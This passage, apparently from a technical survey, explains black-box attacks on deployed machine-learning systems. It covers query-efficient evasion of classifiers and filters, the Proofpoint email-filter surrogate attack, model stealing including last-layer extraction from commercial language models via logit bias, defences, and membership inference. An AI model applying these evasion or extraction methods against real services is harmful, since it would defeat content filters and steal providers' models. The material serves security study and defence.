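The first attack of this kind, the Boundary Attack, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) report in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that later attacks need 10 to 1,000 times fewer. They ran several attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and counted the queries each needed to reduce the median change to a fixed size. They also counted what they call flagged queries, which the model put in the class the attacker was trying to escape.

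| Attack | Size of change reached | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Total length 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | Total length 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | Total length 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | Total length 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | 8 of 255 colour levels | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | 8 of 255 colour levels | 328 | 244 |

RayS is much faster because it searches fewer possibilities. It changes every colour value by the same amount and searches only for which values should go up and which should go down. In each round it reverses the directions inside one rectangle and checks, with a single query, whether the new pattern still fools the model at the current strength. If it does, RayS uses bisection to find how much weaker the pattern can be. RayS stalls before it reaches the smallest changes, and HopSkipJump eventually finds smaller ones.

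About a third of the owners who allowed any queries told Grosse and colleagues that their cap was below 100. Such a cap would stop even RayS on a typical image in this test.

Deployed systems add obstacles that laboratory tests often leave out. They accept only whole colour levels, so an attacker can't try the very fine adjustments that most of these attacks rely on. Pearce and Severi warn that saving an image as a JPEG can ruin a prepared change. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran RayS on 200 images against a commercial detector of sexual content, it took 225 queries to reach a median change of 32 colour levels, four times the size in the table. The changes were noticeable, but the content was still recognisable, which is enough for someone posting a banned image.

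### Outcomes that reveal the label

An owner who never returns a prediction may still reveal it by acting on it, as the bank does when it declines a shopper's card. A user notices when a platform removes a post, and a spammer can open an account with the recipients' mail provider and check which messages arrive. Debenedetti and colleagues list a phone's unlock mechanism as a target for decision-based attacks, since anyone holding the phone can see whether it unlocked.

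An outcome is usually less reliable than a label. Banks also decline payments for lack of funds, and a single misleading decline sends a bisection into the wrong half of the range. But a payment that succeeds has certainly passed the fraud model, so the fraudster needs to repeat only declined payments. Even if every step took three payments, the nine-step search would take 27.

Acting late also hinders the attacker. If the bank reversed fraudulent payments a day later instead of declining them, the nine-step search would take nine days. A fraudster with ten accounts could test ten ages at once, which cuts the range into eleven parts each day and reaches the same precision in three days. Delay makes the search slower or more expensive, but it can also cost the bank money, because the bank has let the payment go in the meantime. Some feedback is unavoidable, because a person whose payment is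 stopped will find out.

### The cost of a flagged query

Most attack papers count all queries equally. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for a security filter, because a platform simply publishes a harmless photo but may suspend the account that uploaded a banned one. They propose measuring an attack by

cost = (all queries) · c₀ + (flagged queries) · c_flagged

where c₀ is the cost of sending any query and c_flagged is the extra cost when the filter flags it. At least half the queries of every attack in the table were flagged ones, because an attacker searching beside the boundary is often on the wrong side of it.

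Bisection is a poor method if the fraudster wants few flagged payments, because the bank would typically flag about half of the nine it takes. The problem resembles a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible. With one egg, the only safe plan is to start at the bottom and go up a floor at a time. The fraudster can likewise start with an account at x2 = 4.5, which gets through, and try younger accounts in steps of 0.01 until the bank declines one. This takes up to 400 payments, but the bank flags only one of them. A compromise is to go down in steps of 0.2 until the first decline, return to the last age that passed, and continue from there in steps of 0.01. That takes at most 40 payments, with two flagged.

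Debenedetti and colleagues added this method to the existing attacks. It helps where an attack measures the distance to the boundary, but not where it tests random patterns, as HopSkipJump does in step 2, because the attacker can't know beforehand which patterns will pass. OPT gained the most, because it uses nearly all its queries to measure distances. On ResNet-50 its flagged queries fell to about a seventh, but it needed some 350 times as many unflagged ones. RayS, which uses nearly two thirds of its queries that way, had a better trade-off. Its flagged queries fell by more than half, for about 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. Against the commercial detector, the modified RayS made 311 queries, 79 of them flagged, compared with 225 and 172 for the original. By the formula, the modified attack has a lower total cost whenever a flag adds more than about 0.9 times the cost of an ordinary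 query, which is surely true of any filter that penalises users.

The trade-off is far worse for HopSkipJump. On ResNet-50, the modified attack reduced flagged queries by a factor of about 1.6 but increased unflagged ones by a factor of about 1,400. Based on the figures in the table, it made about 3,300 additional unflagged queries for each flagged query it avoided.

Whether the modified attacks are worthwhile depends on how much more a flagged query costs than an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated this from rules that platforms had published by 2023. Facebook, for example, restricted an account for a day after seven violations but let users put up to 1,000 photos in an album. They estimated that a flagged query costs an attacker roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one, which would put the modified HopSkipJump near break-even. At seven flags per account, the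 attack on the commercial detector would use up 12 accounts with the modified RayS and 25 with the original. These figures are rough, because a patient attacker could wait out the one-day restriction and reuse the accounts, while a platform that linked the accounts would make both attacks more expensive.

Score-based attacks do badly on this measure even though each query gives the attacker more information. They usually start with the input the attacker wants to get through and improve it step by step, so the filter flags almost every attempt until the last. In the opening example, the bank flagged both of the payments used to locate the threshold.

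### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker can avoid most live queries by searching on a surrogate. The blind fraudster in the previous section couldn't tell a good surrogate from a bad one. The bad one gave account age a weight of −1.2 and led to x2 = 1.83, which the bank flagged. A fraudster who can see the result can correct this surrogate. If the result includes the score of 0.66, the fraudster can compute its logit, 0.67, where the surrogate predicted a logit of 0. Comparing the score with the one at x2 = 0.5 then gives the right weight of −1. If the result is only a label, the fraudster learns that the surrogate overestimated the effect of account age and can reduce its weight and try again.

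Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues turned this into a general method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), using only the labels the target returns. To attack a classifier of handwritten digits, the attacker starts with about a hundred images, submits them to the target for labelling, and trains a surrogate on the results. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradient to alter each image in the direction that changes the surrogate's answer fastest, has the target label the altered images, adds them to the collection, and trains again. Each round concentrates the new queries where they reveal most about the target's boundaries and doubles the number of images, so three rounds turn 100 images into 800.

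The attacker then uses standard white-box methods to prepare evasive inputs on the surrogate. A digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84% of these inputs. With surrogates trained on 800 queries, the misclassification rates were 96% for a model hosted by Amazon and 89% for one hosted by Google. Classifying digits is a simple task, so these figures don't apply to a modern image or malware model.

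HopSkipJump and RayS need new queries for every image, while a surrogate needs its queries only once and can then help prepare any number of attacks. A limit on live queries makes the surrogate less accurate, but doesn't limit how long the attacker can search on it. The attacker can also use the surrogate to find a promising input, then use a few live queries to improve it.

Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the surrogate needs examples from both sides of the boundary to learn where it lies, so the attacker still has to send some that the filter will flag. How much this matters depends on the product. Being flagged probably does little harm to an attacker who is testing antivirus software, since customers run it because they may have infected files. In one case recorded by MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, researchers scanned a collection of malicious and clean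 files with Kaspersky's antimalware product and trained a surrogate on its verdicts. They took apart the component that ran on their own computer to work out which features of a file the product used. Most of the malware files they then prepared using the surrogate evaded the real detector.

MITRE ATLAS records a similar attack on machine translation services. Researchers collected translations through a public application, trained copies of the translation models on them, and used the copies to find inputs that made the real services drop sentences or produce vulgar text.

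### The Proofpoint email filter

Proofpoint's widely used email filter was accidentally returning confidence scores to its users four years before Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that any security-critical system would do so. Pearce and Landers (2019) published the code for an attack on Proofpoint's email scoring system in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, after presenting the attack that year at the security conference DerbyCon under the name Proof Pudding.

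Proofpoint Email Protection checks incoming messages for organisations. It wrote its spam scores into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide, so that the customer's other systems could use them. Those systems were trusted, but the headers could also reach the sender. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), if someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the filter could score the message and pass it to the customer's mail server, which returned it to the sender as undeliverable with the headers still attached. Anyone who could send an email could therefore submit text of their choice and receive its scores.

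According to MITRE ATLAS, the attack had five steps:

1. The researchers noticed the scores in the headers.
2. They sent many emails through the system and collected the scores.
3. They trained a neural network to predict the scores from the words in each email, ignoring word order. The headers held several scores, and they picked one called "mlxlogscore" because it correlated with the spam and phishing scores. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages.
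4. They searched the surrogate for words that raised or lowered the score. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised it, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it.
5. They wrote malicious emails using what they had learned, and these received better scores from the real filter and got past it.

Only step 2 required many live queries, and those emails didn't have to be malicious or resemble the final attack. The search for useful words took place entirely on the surrogate, where Proofpoint couldn't see or limit it.

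Proofpoint disputed how much this mattered, saying that the researchers had modelled an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the engine looked for spam, not viruses or malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. Under these conditions, a surrogate trained on old scores would gradually go out of date. But frequent updates help only if they change which words the filter favours, and Proofpoint didn't report how quickly that happened. The evidence shows that the method worked, but the MITRE ATLAS account gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often it would have worked against a typical customer.

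MITRE's official vulnerability record, *CVE-2019-20634*, published in March 2020, rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, with a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. These ratings fit the leak of the scores but not the attacker's goal, which the same record describes as delivering malicious emails, an attack on the filter's integrity. A reviewer who read only the rating could easily take the leak for a minor disclosure and miss the evasion it made possible.

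Proofpoint recommended that customers reject messages to invalid addresses before they reached the mail server, so that no scored copy would come back. Customers could also stop adding the headers, which Proofpoint said would not make the product less effective. Either measure would have kept the scores from outsiders who relied on returned mail. However, the filter also responded to emails that scored too low with an error marking them as spam, according to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. A sender who received that error would still have learned how the filter classified the email.

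## Model stealing by consumers of predictions

An attacker who wants to evade a model often needs only a rough copy of it. A shop that wants to stop paying the bank for fraud scores, or a competitor that wants to sell them, needs a copy good enough to replace the original. The quality needed largely determines how many queries the attacker must make and how detailed the outputs must be.

### Kinds of copy

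*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts copies of a model by what the attacker wants from them. A task-accurate copy does the job about as well as the original, whether or not it makes the same mistakes. A high-fidelity copy gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones, on the inputs that matter to the attacker. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same answer as the original on every possible input.

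If the bank's model wrongly flags wedding gifts, a competitor would prefer a copy without that fault, but someone planning an evasion wants the fault copied too, because the plan depends on how the real model behaves.

Recovering the exact parameters is an even stricter goal, and for most neural networks it is impossible from outputs alone. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network's outputs stay the same if all the weights into a ReLU neuron and its constant are doubled and the weights out of it are halved, or if the neurons in a layer are reordered. An attacker can therefore at best find one of many networks that behave identically. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that checking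 whether two networks agree on every input is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

### Solving for the parameters

The example scorer's scores, by contrast, determine its four parameters completely. Someone with query access can find the parameters by sending one payment with all three inputs at zero and three more, each with a different input set to 1 and the others at zero.

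| Query (x1, x2, x3) | Score | Logit of the score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.119 | −2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The weights multiply zeros in the first query, so the logit is the constant term, or bias, −1. Each of the other logits is the bias plus one weight. Subtracting the bias from each gives 1 + 1 = 2, −2 + 1 = −1 and −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which are the three weights.

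The same method works for any model of this type. With d inputs there are d weights and one bias, and each score supplies one linear equation:

w1·x1 + … + wd·xd + b = logit(score)

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient, as long as no equation follows from the others. Randomly chosen inputs almost always meet this condition. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so copying a model trained on a billion payments takes no more queries than copying one trained on a thousand.

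Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on a range of public datasets and copied each with d + 1 queries, 41 on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices at the time, each theft would have cost less than 10 cents. A cap of 100 queries per user would stop most of the evasion searches in the previous section but would leave many of these models unprotected.

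They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services. On Amazon's, they copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries, in 70 seconds and for 7 cents. The classifier had ten classes and 64 inputs, so it had 10 × 65 = 650 parameters. An income model took more queries, 1,485 for 15 cents, because Amazon sorted each numerical input into ranges before passing it to the model. The attackers first had to find the edges of those ranges by watching where the output changed.

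The other service, BigML, let owners charge customers for predictions from decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input and ends at a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence. The label and confidence together often identify the leaf. Although there is no equation to solve, an attacker can therefore reconstruct the tests by changing one feature of the input at a time and noting when the response switches to another leaf's. BigML also accepted incomplete inputs, and its response revealed which test would have come next. Using incomplete inputs, Tramèr and colleagues copied a credit model with 26 leaves in 1,150 queries, compared with 1,722 without them. Any customer who expected to buy more than 1,150 predictions from that model could have saved money by copying it.

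### Copying from observed inputs

A passive observer can solve the same equations. For example, someone at a shop could do so after seeing the inputs and the bank's scores for three payments discussed earlier.

| Payment (x1, x2, x3) | Score | Logit of the score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| (0.7, 1, 1) | 0.475 | −0.1 |
| (1.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.88 | 2 |

The first two payments differ only in x1. Lowering it by 0.3 lowers the logit by 0.6, so its weight is 2. Comparing the first and third payments gives −1 for the weight of x2. But x3 is 1 in all three, so the observer learns only that its weight and the bias add up to −0.5. A fourth payment with another value of x3 separates the two. If (1, 1, 3) scores 0.82, its logit is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for (1, 1, 1), so the weight of x3 is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5 and the bias is −1.

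Someone who can choose inputs sends that fourth payment immediately, but the observer has to wait for a customer to make it. If every customer of this shop makes one payment an hour, the fourth payment never arrives. The observer could then assume that x3 has no effect and use a bias of −0.5. The copy would score all of the shop's usual payments correctly, but it would pass a payment of (1, 2, 5), which the bank scores at 0.82 and flags. In general, a copy made from observed inputs is reliable only for similar inputs.

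Scores without inputs don't determine the weights. A logit of 0.5 could come from the weights (2, −1, 0.5) on the payment (1, 1, 1), or from different weights on a different payment. A long list of scores shows how often the bank flags payments, but not which features lead it to flag them.

There is little direct evidence on stealing a model from observed inputs and scores. The closest comes from experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, who could have chosen their queries carefully but picked them at random before seeing any results. An observer who saw the same pairs of inputs and scores would have done just as well. Real traffic is less helpful than random inputs because its inputs tend to be correlated. For instance, if older accounts make larger payments, it takes more examples to separate the effect of account age from that of payment size.

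The choice of queries matters more when the outputs are labels. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2020) treats chosen queries as a form of active learning, in which a training algorithm picks the examples to be labelled. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, picking inputs close to the copy's current decision boundary worked clearly better than picking at random for logistic regressions, but made little difference for small neural networks.

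Passive stealing also gets around defences such as query limits and monitoring for odd queries, because the observer relies on ordinary customers' queries and sends none.

### Training a copy on the outputs

Large neural networks have too many parameters for simple equation solving, but an attacker can still copy them by distillation, which owners also use legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The attacker trains the copy on the target's outputs by minimising

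−(t1·ln c1 + t2·ln c2 + … + tK·ln cK)

averaged over the inputs, where t1 to tK are the target's probabilities for the K classes and c1 to cK are the copy's. The expression is smallest when the two lists match.

The copy learns more from probabilities than from labels. For a photo of a dog, the target might return 0.7 for husky, 0.2 for wolf and 0.1 for fox, which indicates that huskies look more like wolves than like foxes. The label "husky" alone doesn't include this information. Attackers often flatten the probabilities a little to increase the smaller ones. They raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. With T = 1.5, the three probabilities become about 0.59, 0.25 and 0.16.

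Knockoff Nets, an early example by Orekondy and colleagues, trained copies on a target's probabilities and aimed for task accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues then tried the approach on a much larger target, an image classifier with 193 million parameters trained on a billion Instagram photos. Their simulated attacker had only images from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes. The table gives the results for the larger of two copies, trained on a tenth of the collection, about 130,000 images. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the copy's top five guesses. For the last column, the copy also trained on the remaining images, without labels, by learning to predict how far each had been rotated.

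| Source of the labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with rotation practice |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own labels | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| All of the target's probabilities | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| The target's five highest probabilities | 85.0% | 86.1% |

The target scored 97.2%. Training on its outputs worked better than training on human labels, but the copy was still far less accurate than the target. Training on all 1.3 million images narrowed that gap to about three points and reduced the advantage of the target's outputs over ImageNet's own labels to about half a point. An attacker who already has good labels therefore gains little from this kind of theft.

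An attacker with plenty of unlabelled data can train a much more accurate copy from the same number of queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, 250 queries produced a copy with 53% accuracy under ordinary training. With MixMatch, a method that also trains on guessed labels for the remaining images, accuracy rose to 88% with 250 queries and 93% with 4,000, compared with 95.75% for the target. The attacker had the target's training images without their labels, which most attackers can't expect to have. The queries were ordinary images that did not need to be chosen carefully, so a passive observer of a photo service could train a copy in much the same way.

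There is a limit to how closely a trained copy can match the original model. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier using its exact training images and settings. The copies agreed with it on only about 93.4% of test images, and on about 67% of images altered to cause errors. Training starts from random numbers and processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Fixing both sources of randomness raised agreement on the test images only to 93.7%, because graphics processors also introduce small variations. This level of agreement is enough for a competitor who wants a working product, but not for functional equivalence.

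A language model's answers can be used as training data in the same way, with prompts as inputs and the generated text as labels. Providers then have to work out which customers are collecting answers for this purpose.

### Recovering a neural network's weights

Getting beyond the ceiling means calculating the weights instead of training them. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, using the fact that such a network's output changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off. Suppose a network contains the neuron

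ReLU(2·x1 − 1·x2 − 1)

and multiplies its result by 3 before adding it to the output. The attack works like this:

1. Move the input along a straight line and watch for a point where the output's rate of change jumps. At that point some neuron is about to switch. For this one, (1, 1) is such a point, because 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.
2. From there, compare the rate of change on either side for each input in turn. For x1 the jump is 3 × 2 = 6, and for x2 it is 3 × 1 = 3, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. The other neurons don't switch here and contribute nothing to the jump.
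3. Move both inputs together. The jump is 3, which is 6 − 3 and not 6 + 3, so the weights have opposite signs.
4. The neuron could still be (2, −1) or (−2, 1). To find out, choose an input at which every neuron's sum is zero and push this neuron's sum up and then down. The output changes only when the sum becomes positive.
5. Once all the neurons in the hidden layer are known, solve for the weights of the output layer as ordinary linear equations.

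This took about twelve queries per parameter. Copying a digit classifier with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. Copying one with 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million, and the copy's label differed on two images. Using training to repair the remaining errors extended the method to 400,000 parameters, with 99.3% agreement.

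The attack requires raw outputs in 64-bit precision, far more precision than most services return. It also has trouble with deeper networks, because the attacker can't easily tell which layer a switching neuron belongs to or directly control the inputs of later layers, and because small errors in the first layer grow in the next. According to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), later attacks had recovered parameters to full precision in networks of up to three hidden layers trained on random data, but were too slow for larger and deeper networks trained on standard benchmarks.

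Since 2024, cryptographers have also recovered weights from labels alone, which they call the "hard-label" setting. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports extracting a network of 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), however, states that this method's running time grows exponentially and that it was demonstrated on at most four neurons. Both descriptions can be true, because a neuron has one weight per input, so a few neurons with a very large input can have many weights. The second paper presents the first method whose number of queries and running time both grow polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

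*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) challenges that claim. These attacks find a neuron through inputs at which it switches on or off, but some neurons are on for almost every input. The paper shows that a single such neuron can block the attack, and that finding inputs where it switches becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. It also proposes a workaround that works across layers. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports exact recovery of all the neurons' signs in polynomial time, which solves the equivalent of step 4 for labels but doesn't by itself deal with neurons that never seem to switch. Other work requires the attacker to know less. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) doesn't assume the attacker knows the arrangement of layers and neurons, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture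 and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) turns to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

These methods are still far from working on commercial language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives five reasons. Language models take words as inputs, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts. The models also use activation functions other than the ReLU, contain components that the attacks can't handle, are orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered so far, and return outputs of limited precision.

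### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues avoided these obstacles by starting from the output end. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a raw score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. The hidden dimension h is much smaller than l. In the LLaMA models, for example, h is between 4,096 and 8,192, while l is 32,000.

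All l logits are therefore weighted sums of the same h numbers. Imagine a model with three tokens and two internal numbers, a and b, whose last layer computes the logits a, b and a + b. The third logit is the sum of the first two for every prompt, so all responses lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who collects enough responses will notice that they fill only two dimensions and conclude that h = 2.

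For a real model with hidden dimension h, the attacker puts the logits for more than h prompts into a table and applies singular value decomposition, a standard way to count the independent directions in data. In tests on six open models, the result was within one of the true hidden dimension for five. For GPT-2 Small, the attack gave 757 instead of 768 because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

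The same calculation yields the last layer's weights, apart from an unknown mixing of the internal numbers. In the toy model, the attacker can't tell whether the internal numbers are a and b or, say, a + b and a − b, because a suitable last layer would produce the same logits from either pair. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer has about 131 million weights, or roughly 2% of the model.

The calculation uses only the responses, so an observer who saw complete lists of logits but no prompts could also do it. It isn't possible with the example scorer, which returns a single number per payment and so has no relations between outputs to analyse.

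Commercial services didn't return complete lists of logits. Typically, they gave the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a "logit bias" to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features. They added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five alongside the token that was originally the likeliest, and then computed

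original gap = (log-probability of the top token) − (log-probability of the lifted token) + B

If B is 10 and the lifted token comes out 7 above the other, it was originally 3 below. Repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary gives all the logits for one prompt, up to a constant that doesn't matter.

With OpenAI's permission, they ran the attack on its models. The prices are for queries, and estimates are marked as such.

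| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the dimensions were correct. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the stolen layer has no obvious immediate use, and they saw no clear way to steal the next layer. But the hidden dimension gives a hint of a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google had kept secret. After learning of the attack, both companies changed their services to prevent it or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues had found the same weakness independently, so it probably would not have stayed unknown for long.

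Many language models rescale their internal numbers just before the last layer to lie on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Carlini and colleagues showed on a very small model that fitting this ellipsoid removes about half of the uncertainty about the mixing, but the calculation was too slow for large models. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends this idea and finds that the shape formed by the recovered internal numbers can show whether the preceding layer compresses its data through a narrow bottleneck, though this is far less than recovering that layer's weights.

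### Withholding detail

The most obvious defence is to return less information. Rounding scores, the mildest version, does little. Rounded to two decimals, the example scorer's answers to the four queries are 0.27, 0.73, 0.12 and 0.38, and the attacker gets weights of 1.99, −1.00 and 0.51. With one decimal, the weights become 1.69, −1.35 and 0.44, and the copy wrongly passes the payment (1, 1, 1). Further queries would correct this, because each adds an equation with a different rounding error.

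Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding confidences to four or five decimals had no effect on theft from logistic regressions with several classes. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one using only labels. Rounding protected decision trees more. For most of them, three or four decimals made many leaves indistinguishable and severely undermined the attack. Few customers would need the fourth decimal, so an owner can round with little harm to the service, but the protection is limited.

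If the bank returns only labels, the attacker needs more queries. For the example scorer, the attacker can set every input to zero and find how far each one has to move before the bank flags the payment. The attacker uses one query to check the starting point, four to find which direction to move each input, and nine rounds of bisection per input to locate the thresholds at 0.5, −1 and 2. From these 32 queries, eight times as many as with scores, the attacker learns that the weights and bias are in the proportions 2, −1, 0.5 and −1. Their overall scale remains unknown, because multiplying all four by the same positive number never changes a label. The copy can't reproduce the bank's scores, but it gives the same labels except very close to the threshold.

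Tramèr and colleagues measured the difference on larger models. The figures are averages over several datasets.

| Type of model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (perfect copy) | 827 (over 99% agreement) |
| Logistic regression, more classes | 260 (perfect copy) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (about 99%) |

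Returning only labels therefore meant that theft took roughly 20 to 100 times as many queries. At Amazon's 2016 price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, even the largest of these query counts would cost about $11, so the extra queries matter mainly where the owner limits them or charges much more. Withholding scores also prevents legitimate customers from setting their own thresholds or sending borderline cases to a person. An owner can limit this harm by giving scores only to the consumers who need them and can be trusted with them.

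Returning only the highest probabilities hardly affects distillation. The copied image models above did about as well with the target's top five probabilities as with all 1,000. This defense works much better against direct recovery of weights. Jagielski and colleagues say their attack fails if the service removes some probabilities, alters them or returns only labels.

Withholding probabilities from a language model's customers does not stop the attack if they can still set a logit bias, because an attacker can adjust the biases until one token overtakes another. The best version of this attack needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the service returned the top five tokens' probabilities. Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding customers to use a logit bias and request probabilities in the same query, which they say would make the attack about ten times as expensive. For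 ada's last layer, that means about $40 instead of $4. Removing the logit bias would stop the attack as they describe it, but customers use the feature to keep a model's answers within a required format or vocabulary. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of these uses and still block the attack.

Noise has to be the same each time a customer repeats a query. If it changes, an attacker can send the query 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the error to a tenth. Carlini and colleagues tested fixed noise on language model logits and found, as expected, that more noise makes the stolen layer less accurate and the outputs less useful. Storing the model's weights at lower precision, which also introduces small errors, made no meaningful difference to finding the hidden dimension. A more targeted defense pads the last layer with extra dimensions that carry faint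 random signals. This made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768 without materially changing its predictions, though it hides only the width.

Differential privacy, which is also sometimes proposed as a defense, protects the training records but not the model. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The algorithm is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover the weights.

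Explanations can reveal more than scores. Suppose the bank tells a customer how much each input contributed to the weighted sum for the payment (1.5, 0.5, 1), namely 3, −0.5 and 0.5. Dividing by the inputs gives all three weights, and the score then gives the bias, so the customer needs one query instead of four. For neural networks, explanations often report the gradient. Carlini and colleagues cite a proof by Milli and colleagues that gradients allow an almost exact copy of a network with one hidden layer. Withholding explanations slows this attack but doesn't stop it, because Jagielski and colleagues estimated the gradients from small differences between raw outputs. Withholding them can also be a serious loss to honest users, since a person refused a loan has a good reason to ask why. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues note that governments' transparency and accountability rules complicate the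 protection of public services.

Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a provider can withhold that text or show only a summary. This probably makes distillation harder, because a copy trained only on final answers has to learn how to reach them without examples of the steps. How much harder is unclear, since none of the measurements of rounding, labels or noise described here covers reasoning text. The answers can still be used as training data, and honest users have less to check when an answer looks wrong.

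## Training data inference by consumers of predictions

Someone who has copied the example scorer knows how the bank weighs a payment, but not whose payments the scorer was trained on. Those records can be more sensitive than the model. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on cancer patients' records to predict how they will react to a drug. Anyone who can establish that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has cancer, even though the model's predictions don't reveal this.

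### What each attack needs

In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's complete record, usually with the correct answer, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes this as the most general form of leakage. It describes attribute inference and data extraction as stronger attacks because they recover part or all of a record.

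In attribute inference, the attacker has a record with a missing value, tries each possible value, and checks which one best fits the model's output. An attacker can make similar deductions about records outside the training data. Suppose a shop has copied the example scorer and sees a payment with x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and a score of 0.62. The logit is 0.5, so 2 − 1 + 0.5·x3 − 1 = 0.5 and x3 must be 1. The shop now knows how busy the customer's account was in the past hour, even if the bank never trained on that customer's data.

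Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that any useful model lets its users infer something about people, whether or not those people's records were in the training data. If a model links a visible trait to a disease, for example, its users can infer that anyone with the trait is more likely to have the disease. The researchers therefore measure the risk to people in the training data by how much more the model reveals about them than about anyone else.

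For model inversion, an attacker needs to know only the name of a class. The attacker starts with an arbitrary input and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the model's confidence in that class, much like a score-based evasion search. If each class is a person, as in face recognition, the result may resemble that person's face. Vassilev and colleagues note that it resembles the training images without directly reproducing any of them. Data extraction recovers actual training records, and with a language model it may require no prior knowledge of those records.

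| Attack | What the attacker starts with | Must the attacker choose the inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete record | No, if someone else runs the record and the attacker sees the score |
| Attribute inference | A record with a value missing | Usually, to compare the possible values |
| Model inversion | The name of a class | Yes, many times |
| Data extraction from a language model | Nothing, or the opening of a text | No, but choosing the prompts helps a great deal |

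Vassilev and colleagues also list property inference, which reveals facts about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records from one ethnic group.

### What a trusted supplier prevents

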